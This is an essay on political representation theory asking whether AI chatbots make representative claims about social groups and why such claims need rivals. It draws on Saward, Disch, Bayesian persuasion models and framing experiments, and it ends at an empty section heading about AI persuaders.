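# The chatbot as a single voice: rival claims, legitimacy and pluralism by design

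## What is a representative claim, and does a chatbot make one?

A representative claim is a spoken or implied claim that someone or something stands for a group and knows what that group is like or wants. A member of parliament makes one when she tells a minister that her constituents will not accept a hospital closure. Unions, charities, newspapers and celebrities make them too, usually without being elected. The political theorist Saward (2006) built a theory of representation around such claims in *The Representative Claim*. He wanted to shift attention from elections to what people do when they present themselves or others as speaking for a group.

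AI chatbots answer questions in conversation with one user at a time. Some of their answers describe groups of people, such as what farmers think of a trade deal or what young people expect from work. Some political theorists find it acceptable for a person who speaks for a group to also shape what the group wants, provided that rivals can publicly dispute that person's description of the group. A conversation with a chatbot includes no such rival. How much that matters depends on whether a chatbot makes representative claims at all, which depends on what representation is.

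### Interests found and interests made

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) shaped most later work on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, her shortest definition of "represent" is to "make present again". Citizens cannot all sit in the chamber, so somebody brings their voices and opinions into it. For Pitkin, representing well means acting in the interest of the represented and in a way that responds to them. On the usual reading of her book, people first have interests, a representative then finds out what they are and acts on them, and we judge the representative by how well the actions match the interests.

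Political theorists have long disputed whether representatives should be delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or trustees, who follow their own judgement of what is good for those constituents. Saward points out that both roles presuppose interests that the representative can know in advance. Much AI research rests on the same assumption. Language models can now predict survey answers well enough that researchers discuss using them as stand-ins for voters, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that studies in this area usually score a model against a "ground truth" of preferences that people have expressed. It recommends that researchers also consider trustee models, which would act in people's best interests even against their immediate wishes, but these models too would have a target that exists before they produce any output.

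The constructivist theory of representation holds that representatives help to create the groups and preferences they speak for, and do not merely report them. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) noted that political scientists expect good politicians to respond to voters' preferences, yet find that those preferences depend on context. She faulted the expectation rather than the voters. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, Disch (2012) used the term "constituency paradox" for the problem that officials help to create the interests they claim only to represent. In a passage quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), she wrote that the ordinary belief that politicians should follow the public presupposes "that citizens form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions".

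The philosopher Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, gives an example of how constructivism might work. A self-conscious king sees a portrait of himself as a majestic figure, gains confidence, adjusts his posture and becomes majestic. The painter depicted an existing man, who then came to resemble the depiction. Something similar could happen to a nurse with two children who reads that working parents want nurseries to open at seven. She may start to count opening hours among her grievances and to think of herself as a working parent, which is a political category. On this account, the description has this effect only if she accepts it as applying to her.

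The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that people form their political beliefs mostly in families, associations and lasting coalitions, and seldom by introspection. What members of these groups do together in turn influences what each of them wants.

A group may have no settled will even when each member's preferences are settled. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) illustrates this with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins with four of the seven votes. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, b beats a by 9 points to 8. Both methods are respectable, so anyone who announces "what the group wants" has already chosen between them.

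The contrast with Pitkin is easy to exaggerate, though. Disch herself finds in Pitkin the idea that representation is "quasi-performative", meaning that it mobilises constituencies through the interests it claims in their name. Fossen goes further and defends the remark by Pitkin that constructivists most often attack, that the represented must be "somehow logically prior". He takes it to concern justification, not causes. Representatives may well influence what their constituents want, but they still have to justify their actions to those constituents in terms of the constituents' own interests, and neither side has final authority over what those interests are. On this reading, a politician who meant well but ignored criticism would fail Pitkin's test. That seems right, and it means both camps agree that a description of a group has to stay open to challenge, which bears directly on chatbots.

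### Saward's five parts

In Saward's formula, a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which relates to a referent, and offers all this to an audience. In his plainest example, an MP offers herself to her constituency as the embodiment of its interests. She is both the maker of the claim and its subject, the person presented as standing for others. The object is the constituency as she depicts it, and the referent is the district's actual people, including everything about them that she leaves out. Saward likens the gap between object and referent to the one between a Rembrandt self-portrait and Rembrandt. The audience is whoever receives the claim, in this case the constituents. The maker and subject need not be the same person. In another of Saward's examples, somebody tells western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of debt-ridden societies.

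Critics have doubted that the theory needs a referent. *Making representations*, a commentary on the book in which Saward later expanded his article, calls the referent a metaphysical flourish, since he only needs to say that people can interpret the same object in competing ways. Fossen keeps the referent without the metaphysics and defines it as whatever a claim purports to be about. Without a referent, two claims could not conflict. For example, a business lobby and a parents' union contradict each other about working parents only if both mean the same people.

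The depiction matters politically because an MP who persuades a town that its people have some characteristic can then present herself as having a matching quality that makes her fit to represent them. *Making representations* gives the example of an MP who warns that a policy "won't go down well with the hard-working families in my constituency". She sounds as if she is passing on opinion, but she is also telling her listeners that these people are honest and decent, and hinting that the politicians behind the policy are less so.

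People who make representative claims have to build them from terms the audience already recognises, and the audience can reject the claims. Saward cites the 2005 British general election, when the Conservative leader Michael Howard depicted the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but the result largely did not support that depiction.

Saward calls one form of resistance "reading back", in which members of the audience dispute a representative claim, reinterpret it or turn it against its maker. His example is a constituent who retorts, "who are you to tell me what I want?" He holds that no representative claim is immune to this, however hard its maker tries to fix its meaning. Fossen distinguishes two retorts. A person can say "I'm not one of you", which denies that the claim is about her, or "that's not who we are", which accepts membership but rejects how the claim portrays the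 group.

A claim to speak for people can also silence them. It can replace their voice while crediting them with one, and it can make their absence from politics look natural because somebody is already there on their behalf. Saward adds that such claims can become weapons for small elites with privileged access to the technologies and institutions of claim-making. He does not treat silencing as inevitable. Naming a group, even badly, gives its members an identity from which they can object, which people whom no one mentions do not have.

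### A question about childcare

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant what working parents want from childcare policy. The assistant replies that working parents are short of time and money, that they want cheaper places and longer opening hours, and that they feel politicians overlook them. It then offers to draft a list of demands that the user can send to an MP. The parts of Saward's model line up like this:

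| Part | An MP addressing her constituency | The childcare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The MP | The company, acting through its model |
| Subject | The MP | The assistant and its text |
| Object | The constituency as she depicts it | "Working parents", pressed for time and money |
| Referent | The people of the district | All the people who have jobs and children |
| Audience | The constituents | One user |

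Naming the company as the maker needs defending, because the model composes the sentences and nobody at the company sees them before the user does. But a maker in Saward's sense is whoever puts something forward as standing for a group, and he extends the role from politicians to parties and the spin doctors behind them. The company trained the model, influenced how it handles questions about groups, and offers it to the public as something worth consulting. Others can also hold the company responsible, which they cannot do with a model, and this matters a good deal. Bono once said that people in Africa had not asked him to represent them but that he hoped they were glad he did. *Making representations* argues that he should do more than hope. He should ask whether they could speak for themselves, help them to do so if they cannot yet, and failing that find out whether they accept his picture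 of them. One can put those demands to a company. The company still fits the role imperfectly, because unlike a spin doctor it does not know which claim is being made, and knows at most what sort of claims its model tends to produce.

The subject of a representative claim, meaning whoever or whatever does the representing, can also be of two kinds. Fossen illustrates this with a lawyer in court. When the lawyer represents her client before the court, she is the subject. When she represents her client as an innocent bystander in her closing speech, the subject is the speech, just as the portrait rather than the painter depicts the sitter. The assistant's description of working parents is like the speech. Its offer to draft their demands is closer to the lawyer's role, because it presents the assistant as able to find words for them.

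Nobody can simply check the object (the claim's portrayal of a group) against the referent (the group itself). It is unclear, for example, whether "working parents" includes a father on parental leave, or a grandmother who has custody and a part-time job. Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that many social groups have no stable boundary against which to judge a depiction, and that it is unclear who has the authority to decide what misrepresents them. Some of the chatbot's answer, such as the price of a nursery place, is ordinary fact. But the statement that working parents want longer opening hours is a selection from what many different people want. It leaves out parents who would prefer longer paid leave or money to stay at home, as well as what longer hours would mean for nursery staff.

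Whether the audience is likely to object to the claim depends on who the user is. A working parent can read the answer and tell the assistant that she wants something else. If the user is a student or a councillor's researcher, none of the people being discussed are present, and the user, who is the only person able to object, has no particular reason to.

Kids Count On Us, a Minnesota organisation whose job is to make claims about childcare, brings together 500 community-based childcare centres and organises providers, workers and parents. It belongs to ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition that helped to pass a large package of social legislation in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a coalition whose constituencies constantly negotiate their differing interests. When such a group announces what parents want, its members may already have argued about it, and some can complain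 afterwards. The assistant has no members who could debate its list of demands or object to it.

### The objection that an assistant only informs

A developer could reply that it is a category mistake to treat the assistant's answer as a representative claim. The assistant holds no office, seeks no votes and, if a user asks, will probably deny that it represents anybody. It answered a question about working parents much as an encyclopaedia would, and nobody accuses encyclopaedias of speaking for the people they describe.

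The best support for this reply comes from Fossen, who distinguishes a status attribution, which assigns someone the role of representative, from a substantive portrayal, which states what a group is like or what its interests are. Someone can make a portrayal without claiming the role. Saward combines the two when he defines a representative claim as a claim "to represent or to know what represents" someone's interests. Because of that "or", the childcare answer qualifies, but so do opinion polls and much journalism. Fossen cites the theorist Howard Schweber's complaint that a concept this broad loses its practical meaning. The narrower definition at the start of this section, which requires both standing and knowledge, partly avoids this problem and makes the case against the chatbot harder to prove.

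Describing a group is part of claiming to speak for it, because nobody can press a group's demands without first settling what they are. The objection is therefore wrong to treat the two as separate. Fossen imagines a spokesman for retired people who says that he is there to speak for the elderly, that they deserve to enjoy their hard-earned pensions, and that the government should drop its plan to raise the retirement age. He claims a role, describes a group and argues for a policy, and an opponent could dispute any one of these without disputing the others. The assistant in the childcare example never claims the role, but it describes the group and moves towards advocacy by offering to draft demands. The philosopher Linda Alcoff, whom Saward quotes, makes the more general point that speaking about others, like speaking for them, helps to construct who they are and does not merely discover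 it.

So the answer depends on the request. An assistant that corrects a spreadsheet, explains how a tax credit works or lists the nurseries in a town portrays no group and makes no representative claim. If it reports a named polling firm's finding that a certain share of parents favour longer hours, the portrayal belongs mainly to the pollster, who chose the question. The assistant contributes less, by choosing which poll to mention. If it states without a source that "working parents want longer hours", the portrayal is its own. That portrayal is half of a representative claim, and someone else could supply the other half by claiming the standing to speak for those parents.

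Other answers make a full representative claim. When a chatbot drafts a letter that opens "We, the working parents of this town", it writes in the group's voice. The letter is only a draft until the user sends it, and then the user becomes a maker of the claim too, but the chatbot has already decided what "we" want. When a chatbot tells a user what she wants as a working parent, it invites her to see herself as a member of the group and to accept a picture of it, as Saward's politicians do when they call an audience into being. Chatbots can also play a persona, a simulated member of a group who talks in the first person. Engelmann and Susser describe personas as interactive stand-ins for the people they imitate, and a user who asks a simulated working mother about nursery fees receives something very close to a claim to embody working mothers.

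Occasionally someone makes the claim explicitly. In 2017 Nick Gerritsen, in New Zealand, created a virtual politician called SAM and, according to The Loop's *Chatbot politicians*, presented it as a neutral representative of all New Zealanders. The maker of this claim is a person, the subject is a chatbot and the object is a nation. General-purpose assistants are rarely presented this way, and their claims are mostly implicit. Their helpful, knowledgeable answers follow a very familiar style, and Saward suggests that claims tend to stay implicit where their style is familiar and audiences accept the conventions behind them.

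### A claim with no opponent present

So chatbots do make representative claims, though only in some answers and mostly by implication. An MP's claims differ from a chatbot's more in how people respond to them than in their content. Saward explains that any representative claim can be rejected because its audience and other political actors may resist it. An MP's constituents can write to her or vote her out. Opponents who want her seat have reason to tell those voters publicly that she has misread them, so even people who had no doubts of their own can hear the objection.

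A chatbot user can still read back the chatbot's claim, but nobody else can do it for her. If she types that the answer is wrong, the reply comes from the same chatbot that made the claim. Other working parents do not see the exchange, and neither does any organisation that might have described them differently. She may hear those voices elsewhere, on the radio or at the nursery gate, but only she and the chatbot speak in the conversation.

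The same source could supply the missing viewpoints, as when the law requires a broadcaster to be balanced. This is called internal pluralism. The viewpoints could also come from separate, competing sources that each carry their own, as when a town has a conservative newspaper and a socialist one. This is called external pluralism.

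## Why should a claim have to face rivals to be legitimate?

Political scientists often judge representatives by comparing what governments do with what voters want. The political theorist Bryan Garsten begins *Representative government and popular sovereignty* (2009) with such studies. In a classic 1963 study, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes measured how far members of the US House of Representatives agreed with their districts on policy. Later researchers asked whether policy changes when public opinion does. On this approach, a claim to speak for people is good if it matches their views, whether or not anyone has ever disputed it.

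Whether representatives' positions match their constituents' views is a poor test of representation if the representatives helped create those views. A politician who persuades a town to fear a new bypass and then votes against it would pass. Constructivists therefore need another way to tell good representation from bad, and many ask whether other people can contest the representative's claim. They have different reasons for choosing this test, which matter when we ask what a chatbot user lacks.

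### Keeping any claim from becoming final

Garsten thinks the matching studies mistake the purpose of representative government. He wrote that a chief purpose of it is "to multiply and challenge governmental claims to represent the people". Hayat (2019) quotes this passage with approval in *Representation as Proposition*. Garsten draws on Benjamin Constant, the Swiss-French liberal who watched the Jacobins and then Napoleon rule France in the people's name, and on James Madison, one of the main architects of the US Constitution.

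The argument needs roughly three premises. Modern governments take their authority from the people. The people as a whole cannot speak, so somebody has to say what they want. And if nobody can contradict a ruler's account of what the people want, the ruler can treat any opponent as the people's enemy. If all three are true, a constitution should give several bodies their own grounds for claiming to speak for the people. In the United States today, a president, a senator and a member of the House can each say that voters elected them, so none can silence the others by pointing to an election.

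This argument is about governments, which can put people in prison, so it does not transfer directly to newspapers or chatbots, which cannot. The second premise does transfer, because working parents, like a nation, cannot speak as a group. The third transfers only in a weaker form. If nobody contradicts a description of working parents, officials and even the parents themselves may come to take it for the parents' own view. The harm depends on how many people rely on the same source.

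### Acceptance, and the conditions around it

According to Saward (2016), *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, a representative claim has democratic legitimacy to the extent that the "appropriate constituency" keeps accepting it under suitable conditions. This constituency is, roughly, the people the claim-maker purports to speak for, together with any others who recognise the claim as being about them. When an MP tells a minister what nurses want, the claim's legitimacy depends on the nurses accepting it, and they can later withdraw their acceptance.

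Acceptance alone is too easy to obtain to make a claim legitimate. Hayat discusses what the political theorist David Runciman calls the "non-objection criterion", under which a claim stands as long as the people it concerns do not object. But people may not object because they are afraid to, or because they have never heard anyone describe them differently. Pitkin had already pointed out that if satisfaction were the whole test, leaders could pass it by changing their followers' beliefs. She thought this idea, taken to its extreme, became the fascist theory of representation.

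Saward's conditions are meant to exclude such cases. Drawing on the philosopher A. John Simmons's work on consent, he requires that people accept a claim intentionally and voluntarily, without threats of violence or undue burdens. He then adds conditions on the society around the claim. People need many places and occasions for making and hearing claims, and equal access to the resources needed to make them. The claims should vary in kind and come from different sorts of claimant. Claim-makers should respond to criticism, and the system should encourage people to contest what they hear. Finally, an observer should check whether extreme marginalisation shuts some groups out of politics altogether. In his 2010 book, Saward described much of this more simply as an "open society", where citizens can always put themselves forward as representatives without anyone ruling in advance that they are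 illegitimate (Zieliński 2024, *Claims of Contemporary Political Representation Theory*).

Acceptance of a claim is stronger evidence for it when people can also hear rival claims. Suppose nine in ten members of a farmers' union agree with its leader's account of what farmers want. Their agreement is strong evidence for that account if other unions recruit freely and the farming press prints critical letters, but weak evidence if the government has licensed only one union, though the leader may still be right. Saward argues more generally that we learn more from low acceptance in open conditions than from high acceptance in closed ones.

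Hayat goes further and argues that when representatives and the people they represent agree without dispute, we should doubt that their relationship is democratic. That seems too strong. The residents of a flooded street may all agree with the councillor who says they want the drain repaired. What matters is whether a resident who disagreed could have said so and been heard.

Saward also says that a system of representation is less likely to achieve legitimacy when one source or type of claim dominates it and people have little opportunity to contest claims. This part of his theory bears most directly on chatbots, but it is about a whole society. Someone reading one newspaper alone hears no rival either, and Saward would not call the newspaper illegitimate for that reason. On his account, a single conversation without an opponent becomes a problem when users do not meet opposing claims elsewhere,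 or when the same few chatbots become the main place where people hear groups described.

In some settings, such as a dictatorship, nobody can observe whether people accept a claim freely. Saward's second-best test is then to favour claim-makers who work to create open conditions. He names the Nigerian writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, who died for his campaign on behalf of marginalised groups, and Aung San Suu Kyi in Myanmar. But in 2019 Suu Kyi, by then leading a civilian government, defended Myanmar at the International Court of Justice against the accusation of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. People who call for openness while they are out of power may care less about it later, so the test is a weak substitute for actual contest between rival claims.

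### Judging the system or the representative

Disch applies the question to the whole system rather than to the single representative. Her standard is reflexivity, meaning that the process of representation should encourage people to contest it. She told Clementina Gentile Fusillo in *Seeing Like a Representative* (2022) that she looks at which constituencies a system mobilises, which it marginalises, and whether there are systematic patterns. She sees voter suppression in the United States as the work of people who understand that institutions can deactivate a constituency as well as mobilise one, and who use that power deliberately.

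Disch has sat on the city council of Ann Arbor, Michigan, since 2020, and her work there shows why she does not rely on matching. She wants to represent people whom the cost of housing has shut out of the city, and future residents who will live with its climate policy. She told Gentile Fusillo that she often has to work against her present constituents and their interests. She would score lower in a matching study because of this. Her standard would instead require us to know whether the residents can oppose her effectively and whether the excluded people would have anyone to speak for them if she left.

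On this view, a single claim can be one-sided without being at fault. One-sided party manifestos are acceptable because other parties publish their own. A chatbot's developer could likewise argue that newspapers, parties and campaign groups provide the rival claims. Disch's standard allows that reply, but it also allows the opposite complaint, that a system can silence some groups even when every speaker is honest and means well.

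Suzanne Dovi puts the duty back on individual representatives. She worries about politicians who prefer popular policies to democratic norms, and who can dismantle democratic institutions while claiming to act for the people. In *Good Representatives Foster Autonomy*, Dovi (2018) asks representatives to ensure that the people they represent can still challenge and reject the claims made about them. This adds to Saward's test a concern for whether people will be able to reject claims in the future. For example, a mayor whom most of the town adores might use her popularity to drive the local paper out of business. She fails Dovi's test even if the town freely accepts her claims now, because it will have a harder time refusing them later.

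A representative could do part of what Dovi asks without a rival, by publishing her evidence or holding meetings where people can object. But people will find it hard to reject her portrayal of them if they have never seen another one.

Rivals can also compete without giving the represented any say. Hayat describes a form of representation in which leaders impose an identity on a group and, even when they compete, compete only with each other. He wants the represented to test the claims. His example is from Paris in 1848, when the new provisional government set up a commission of workers' delegates at the Luxembourg Palace, hoping that the workers would quietly discuss reforms instead of demonstrating. The delegates used this official voice to replace the government's picture of the workers. They refused to sit until the government met their demands, which led to the first social legislation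 in modern France, and they went on to settle workplace disputes and encourage workers' associations. After the commission closed, some of them formed the core of new workers' organisations.

### Three objections to relying on rivals

Rivals may all have the same blind spots. Hayat recalls that bell hooks criticised the early feminist movement in the United States for treating the experience of white women as that of American women in general. A second organisation run by similar women would probably have made the same mistake. Saward gives the example of Aboriginal Australians, who have equal votes but were long left out of the national story. He accepts that even a political system open to many kinds of unofficial spokesperson cannot remedy some inequalities.

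His condition that claims should vary is a partial answer. Unelected groups can take up a grievance that is too small, sudden or spread across borders for a party to bother with. Black feminists eventually challenged the movement's idea of "women", and in Hayat's account the movement changed that idea without breaking up. Two rivals who notice different things are therefore worth more than ten who agree about what matters. But variety does not help people who have no spokesperson at all, and any objection comes late. Zieliński argues that representing people without their consent can be a kind of symbolic violence, which a letter rejecting the claim does not automatically undo.

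Competition may also reward manipulation. Ballacci writes in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy* that constructivist theory has ended up confirming what elitist theorists of democracy always maintained, that we cannot understand what voters want apart from the manoeuvres of elites. If so, more rivals may mean more manipulators. A candidate who frightens voters can beat one who informs them, and the loser may then decide to frighten voters too.

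A speaker without rivals can also manipulate people, and has nobody to expose him. But rivals expose only the distortions they do not profit from. If both parties in a town depend on homeowners, both may flatter them, and neither will point it out. According to Ballacci, some theorists reply that we should judge a system by the opportunities it gives civil society to challenge those in power. This brings in critics who are not running for office, but they help only if the audience can weigh what they say. Šíma (2026), in *‘Thinking Where I Am Not’*, observes that constructivists assume a judging audience but have little theory of how it judges. Whether a second message protects people from the first is an empirical question, which researchers have tested by showing people one side or both.

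The objection that constructivists have taken most seriously is that contest cannot separate good claims from bad without an independent standard. In the title of a 2015 article, Disch asked whether the constructivist turn was a "normative dead-end". A man might declare himself the voice of a neglected region, threaten nobody, debate every rival, and win a large and willing following with a false story about who is to blame for the region's poverty. He would seem to meet all of Saward's conditions. Christopher Lord and Johannes Pollak have asked how constructivists can tell legitimate claims from preposterous ones, and Dovi and Eline Severs have called for a return to the ethics of representation.

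Saward replies to these critics in *Making representations*, a conference paper with the same main title as the commentary on his book. He thinks they assume a viewpoint above the practices that produce representation. In his view, only citizens can make a claim democratically legitimate, and a theorist should study how and under what conditions they judge claims, not judge in their place. Disch defended him on similar grounds. Zieliński quotes her as arguing that anyone who wants to assess claims democratically has to leave the decision to the claims' would-be constituents.

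Part of this dispute is about the word "legitimate". Saward separates democratic legitimacy from moral rightness, so he can say that the man's followers have made him their representative and also that he is misleading them. This position is coherent, though critics who want the word to cover moral rightness too will find it unsatisfying.

Saward's reply also overreaches because equal access, freedom from coercion and openness to criticism are standards that no contest established. Disch is more candid about this. She told Gentile Fusillo that her belief in a broadly inclusive democracy is a value commitment, not a theory, and that it lets her judge how democratic a system is. Constructivists therefore have an independent standard for the conditions of a contest but not for its outcome. That is enough to escape the dead end, but it limits what they can conclude. When a claim has survived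 good rivals, people have some reason to trust its acceptance. The claim may still be false or unjust, and people have other ways to find that out, such as counting the families on a nursery's waiting list.

### What a rival supplies

These theorists' arguments suggest five things that a rival does for the people a claim describes. None of the theorists gives such a list, so this one is a new synthesis, and each of them might want to change it.

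A rival has an independent motive to object, because she gains by finding fault with the claim and does not answer to the person who made it. If an MP says that his constituents oppose a hospital closure, for example, an opposition candidate has every reason to check whether they do. Madison's constitution relies on such motives when it sets the ambitions of one office-holder against those of another, and John Stuart Mill, for a related reason, wanted people to hear arguments from those who really believe them. Someone who objects only because the claim-maker asked her to can stop whenever he tells her to.

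Rivals also make objections public. Disch's and Saward's conditions both depend on this, because a private complaint doesn't affect whether anyone else accepts the claim. When a health minister announces that nurses are content with a pay offer, a union leader who denies it on the evening news reaches thousands of nurses who each thought they were the only one refusing.

The third function is comparison. A person who sees two descriptions of the same group can notice what each leaves out, which is difficult with only one. If one party describes a town's residents as hard-pressed motorists and another describes them as parents worried about exhaust fumes, a woman who drives her children to school can see that each describes only part of her situation, without having to believe either party.

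Sometimes the rival has a different agenda and disputes the question instead of the answer. The delegates of 1848 did this when they turned a discussion about reform into a set of demands. A small party may do it by asking why the buses stopped running while the two large parties argue about where to build a road. Rivals that overlook the same issues fail at this function, even if they perform the other four well.

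Finally, rivals give people who reject a claim someone else to support, and the first speaker loses their support when they switch. For example, part-time workers who feel that their union ignores them can join a different one, and the first union loses their subscriptions.

One person or institution may supply some of these functions without the others. A newspaper columnist can offer publicity and comparison, but nobody can vote for her. Two parties that depend on the same donor give voters a choice, but neither has much reason to mention the donor. A committee chair who asks a colleague to play devil's advocate gets an opposing argument, but only for the length of the meeting, and the colleague may not believe it and has no followers outside the room.

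## What changes when people hear one side or both?

A speaker can mislead people without lying by choosing what to find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out the limits of this tactic. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, so no listener would be harder to mislead.

In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know this. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. He decides which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

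If he finds out nothing, the judge acquits everybody, because 30% is below her threshold. If his investigation settles every case, she convicts the 30 guilty people in every 100. He does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. In 100 cases it then points to all 30 guilty people and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. For anyone it incriminates, the judge calculates:

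P(guilty | incriminated) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

She convicts all 60. She knows that only 30 of them can be guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she cannot tell which ones are guilty. The prosecutor cannot get any more convictions this way, because if the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, only 30 out of 61 would be guilty, and she would acquit them all.

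The limit exists because a rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average to the belief she started with. The judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages 30%. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore her starting belief divided by her threshold, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If she convicted only when she was 90% sure, the highest rate would fall to 0.3/0.9, or a third, still more than the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

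This investigation does not make the judge right more often. Without it, she would acquit everybody and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. A campaign group could do something similar by asking parents only the questions most likely to produce support for longer nursery hours and publishing every answer.

### Adding an opponent

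*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) added a defence lawyer to the example. He wants acquittals regardless of guilt, and he too can commission any evidence he likes. If he were the only lawyer, he would commission none, since the judge acquits by default.

Suppose the prosecutor keeps to the investigation that wins him 60 convictions. Exactly half of those 60 defendants are guilty, so a little more evidence can change the judge's decision. The defence lawyer can commission a test that proves one defendant guilty and reveals nothing else about the other 59. The judge convicts that defendant but acquits the other 59, because only 29 of them, just under half, are guilty. But the prosecutor can reply with a test that clears one innocent person. That leaves 29 guilty people out of 58, exactly half again, so the judge convicts all 58.

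In the model, the lawyers choose their evidence at the same time, but the turn-by-turn exchange shows why partial disclosure isn't stable. If the judge thinks guilt is possible but less than 50% likely, the prosecutor gains by adding evidence. If she thinks it is at least 50% likely but not certain, the defence lawyer does. Neither can withdraw what the other has revealed. Only when the judge is certain about every defendant does neither lawyer gain by adding more, so full disclosure is the only stable outcome.

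| Who supplies evidence | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor alone | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Defence lawyer alone | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Both | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Both lawyers do worse than they would have done alone, and the judge is right every time. She could have got the same result by ordering the prosecutor to investigate every case thoroughly, but then she would have to know what a thorough investigation looks like and check that he had done one. The defence lawyer does this work without being ordered to because, as a rival, he has his own motive to object.

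### When opponents leave people uninformed

Full disclosure depends on strong assumptions. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) call the effect of competition on information "ambiguous in general". They identify a condition under which competing speakers will reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their individual aims. Roughly, each speaker must be able to bring about any outcome that leaves the listener better informed, without help and regardless of what the others reveal. A defence lawyer who cannot afford a forensic laboratory, for example, does not meet this condition.

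In the courtroom example, gathering evidence takes no money or effort, each lawyer can tailor his evidence to his opponent's, and neither has private knowledge that his choice of evidence might reveal. The judge also takes in everything she hears without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that, under this last assumption, a speaker can't drown out his opponent with useless messages. Most people are easier to distract than this judge. A voter with ten minutes may well miss one important fact among forty trivial ones.

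The speakers' interests also have to conflict on the point the listener needs to know about. In another of their examples, two firms sell competing products at the same price and can publish verifiable facts about either one. Both products may be good, both may be bad, or only the second firm's may be good. The consumer always learns whether the second firm has the only good product, because the firms want her to believe different things about that. She may never learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think they are good. For the same reason, two parties that both depend on homeowners' votes may not challenge each other's flattery of homeowners.

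Lawyers can also share an interest in secrecy. In a variant of the trial, the defendant has confessed to terrorism, and the only question is whether the CIA tortured him. Both lawyers worry that the answer would help terrorist groups train their members. If they are moderately worried, they may reveal some evidence but still leave the judge in doubt. If they are worried enough, neither wants to reveal anything, so the judge learns nothing from them.

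Whether a second speaker helps also depends on the listener. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied speakers who give a decision maker verifiable information. A sophisticated listener who knows what a speaker wants and what he could have proved may not need a second speaker, because she can treat silence as bad news. For example, if a car dealer could show her a service history and doesn't, she assumes the worst. A naive or poorly informed listener cannot do this. Competition between speakers does not generally solve her problem, but it can if their interests are opposed enough that one of them gains from revealing each relevant fact.

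Someone who asks a chatbot what working parents want is often a poorly informed listener in this sense. She asks because she doesn't know, so she probably wouldn't notice if the answer omitted parental leave. According to Milgrom and Roberts's results, listeners like her have the greatest need for opposed speakers.

Some laboratory evidence supports these models' predictions. Wu and Ye's experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (the same title as the theoretical paper), compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The lone senders used noisy evidence, as the prosecutor does, and the receivers followed it. The competing senders revealed more in total, and the first of them relied less on noise.

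### Competing frames

Politicians who agree on the facts often compete over which facts matter. A frame is a description that makes one consideration prominent. For example, a rally can be described as an exercise of free speech or as a threat to public safety. In an experiment by Sniderman and Theriault, 85% of respondents would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence instead.

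A 40-point gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants representatives to follow public opinion, because a politician could find a majority on either side by choosing the preamble. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that most such experiments gave each person only one frame, while voters in a democracy usually hear the opposing one as well. In their experiments, respondents who were given both frames tended to choose the side that fitted their values.

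James Druckman (2004) tested the same idea in *Political Preference Formation*, using problems in which the two frames are logically equivalent. The best known is Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In their original experiment, 72% of people chose a programme that would certainly save 200 over a gamble on saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Some of Druckman's participants read only one wording, while others also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Encountering the other wording greatly reduced the effect of the frame and often removed it.

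In these results, opposing frames seem to cancel out, leaving people with something closer to their own opinion. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) found that this happens only sometimes. They first asked people how persuasive various arguments were, and used the answers to separate strong frames from weak ones. They then gave other participants different combinations of frames about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to rally. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. When a strong frame was set against a weak one, the strong frame had more influence, even if participants saw the weak one more often. Sometimes the weak frame pushed people towards the other side.

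So a second message protects people from the first only if it is about as persuasive. In these experiments, a strong frame is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is true or fair. If the better-funded side can afford to test its arguments in advance, for example, it may win even when people hear both sides.

The researchers wrote both frames themselves, and participants still benefited from seeing two. Comparison can therefore help people even when no real opponent is involved, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a single chatbot to present several views. But the researchers had no stake in urban growth, and they chose a persuasive argument for each side because the experiment required it. A speaker who wants to win has a reason to give the other side a weak argument.

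### What one AI persuader can do

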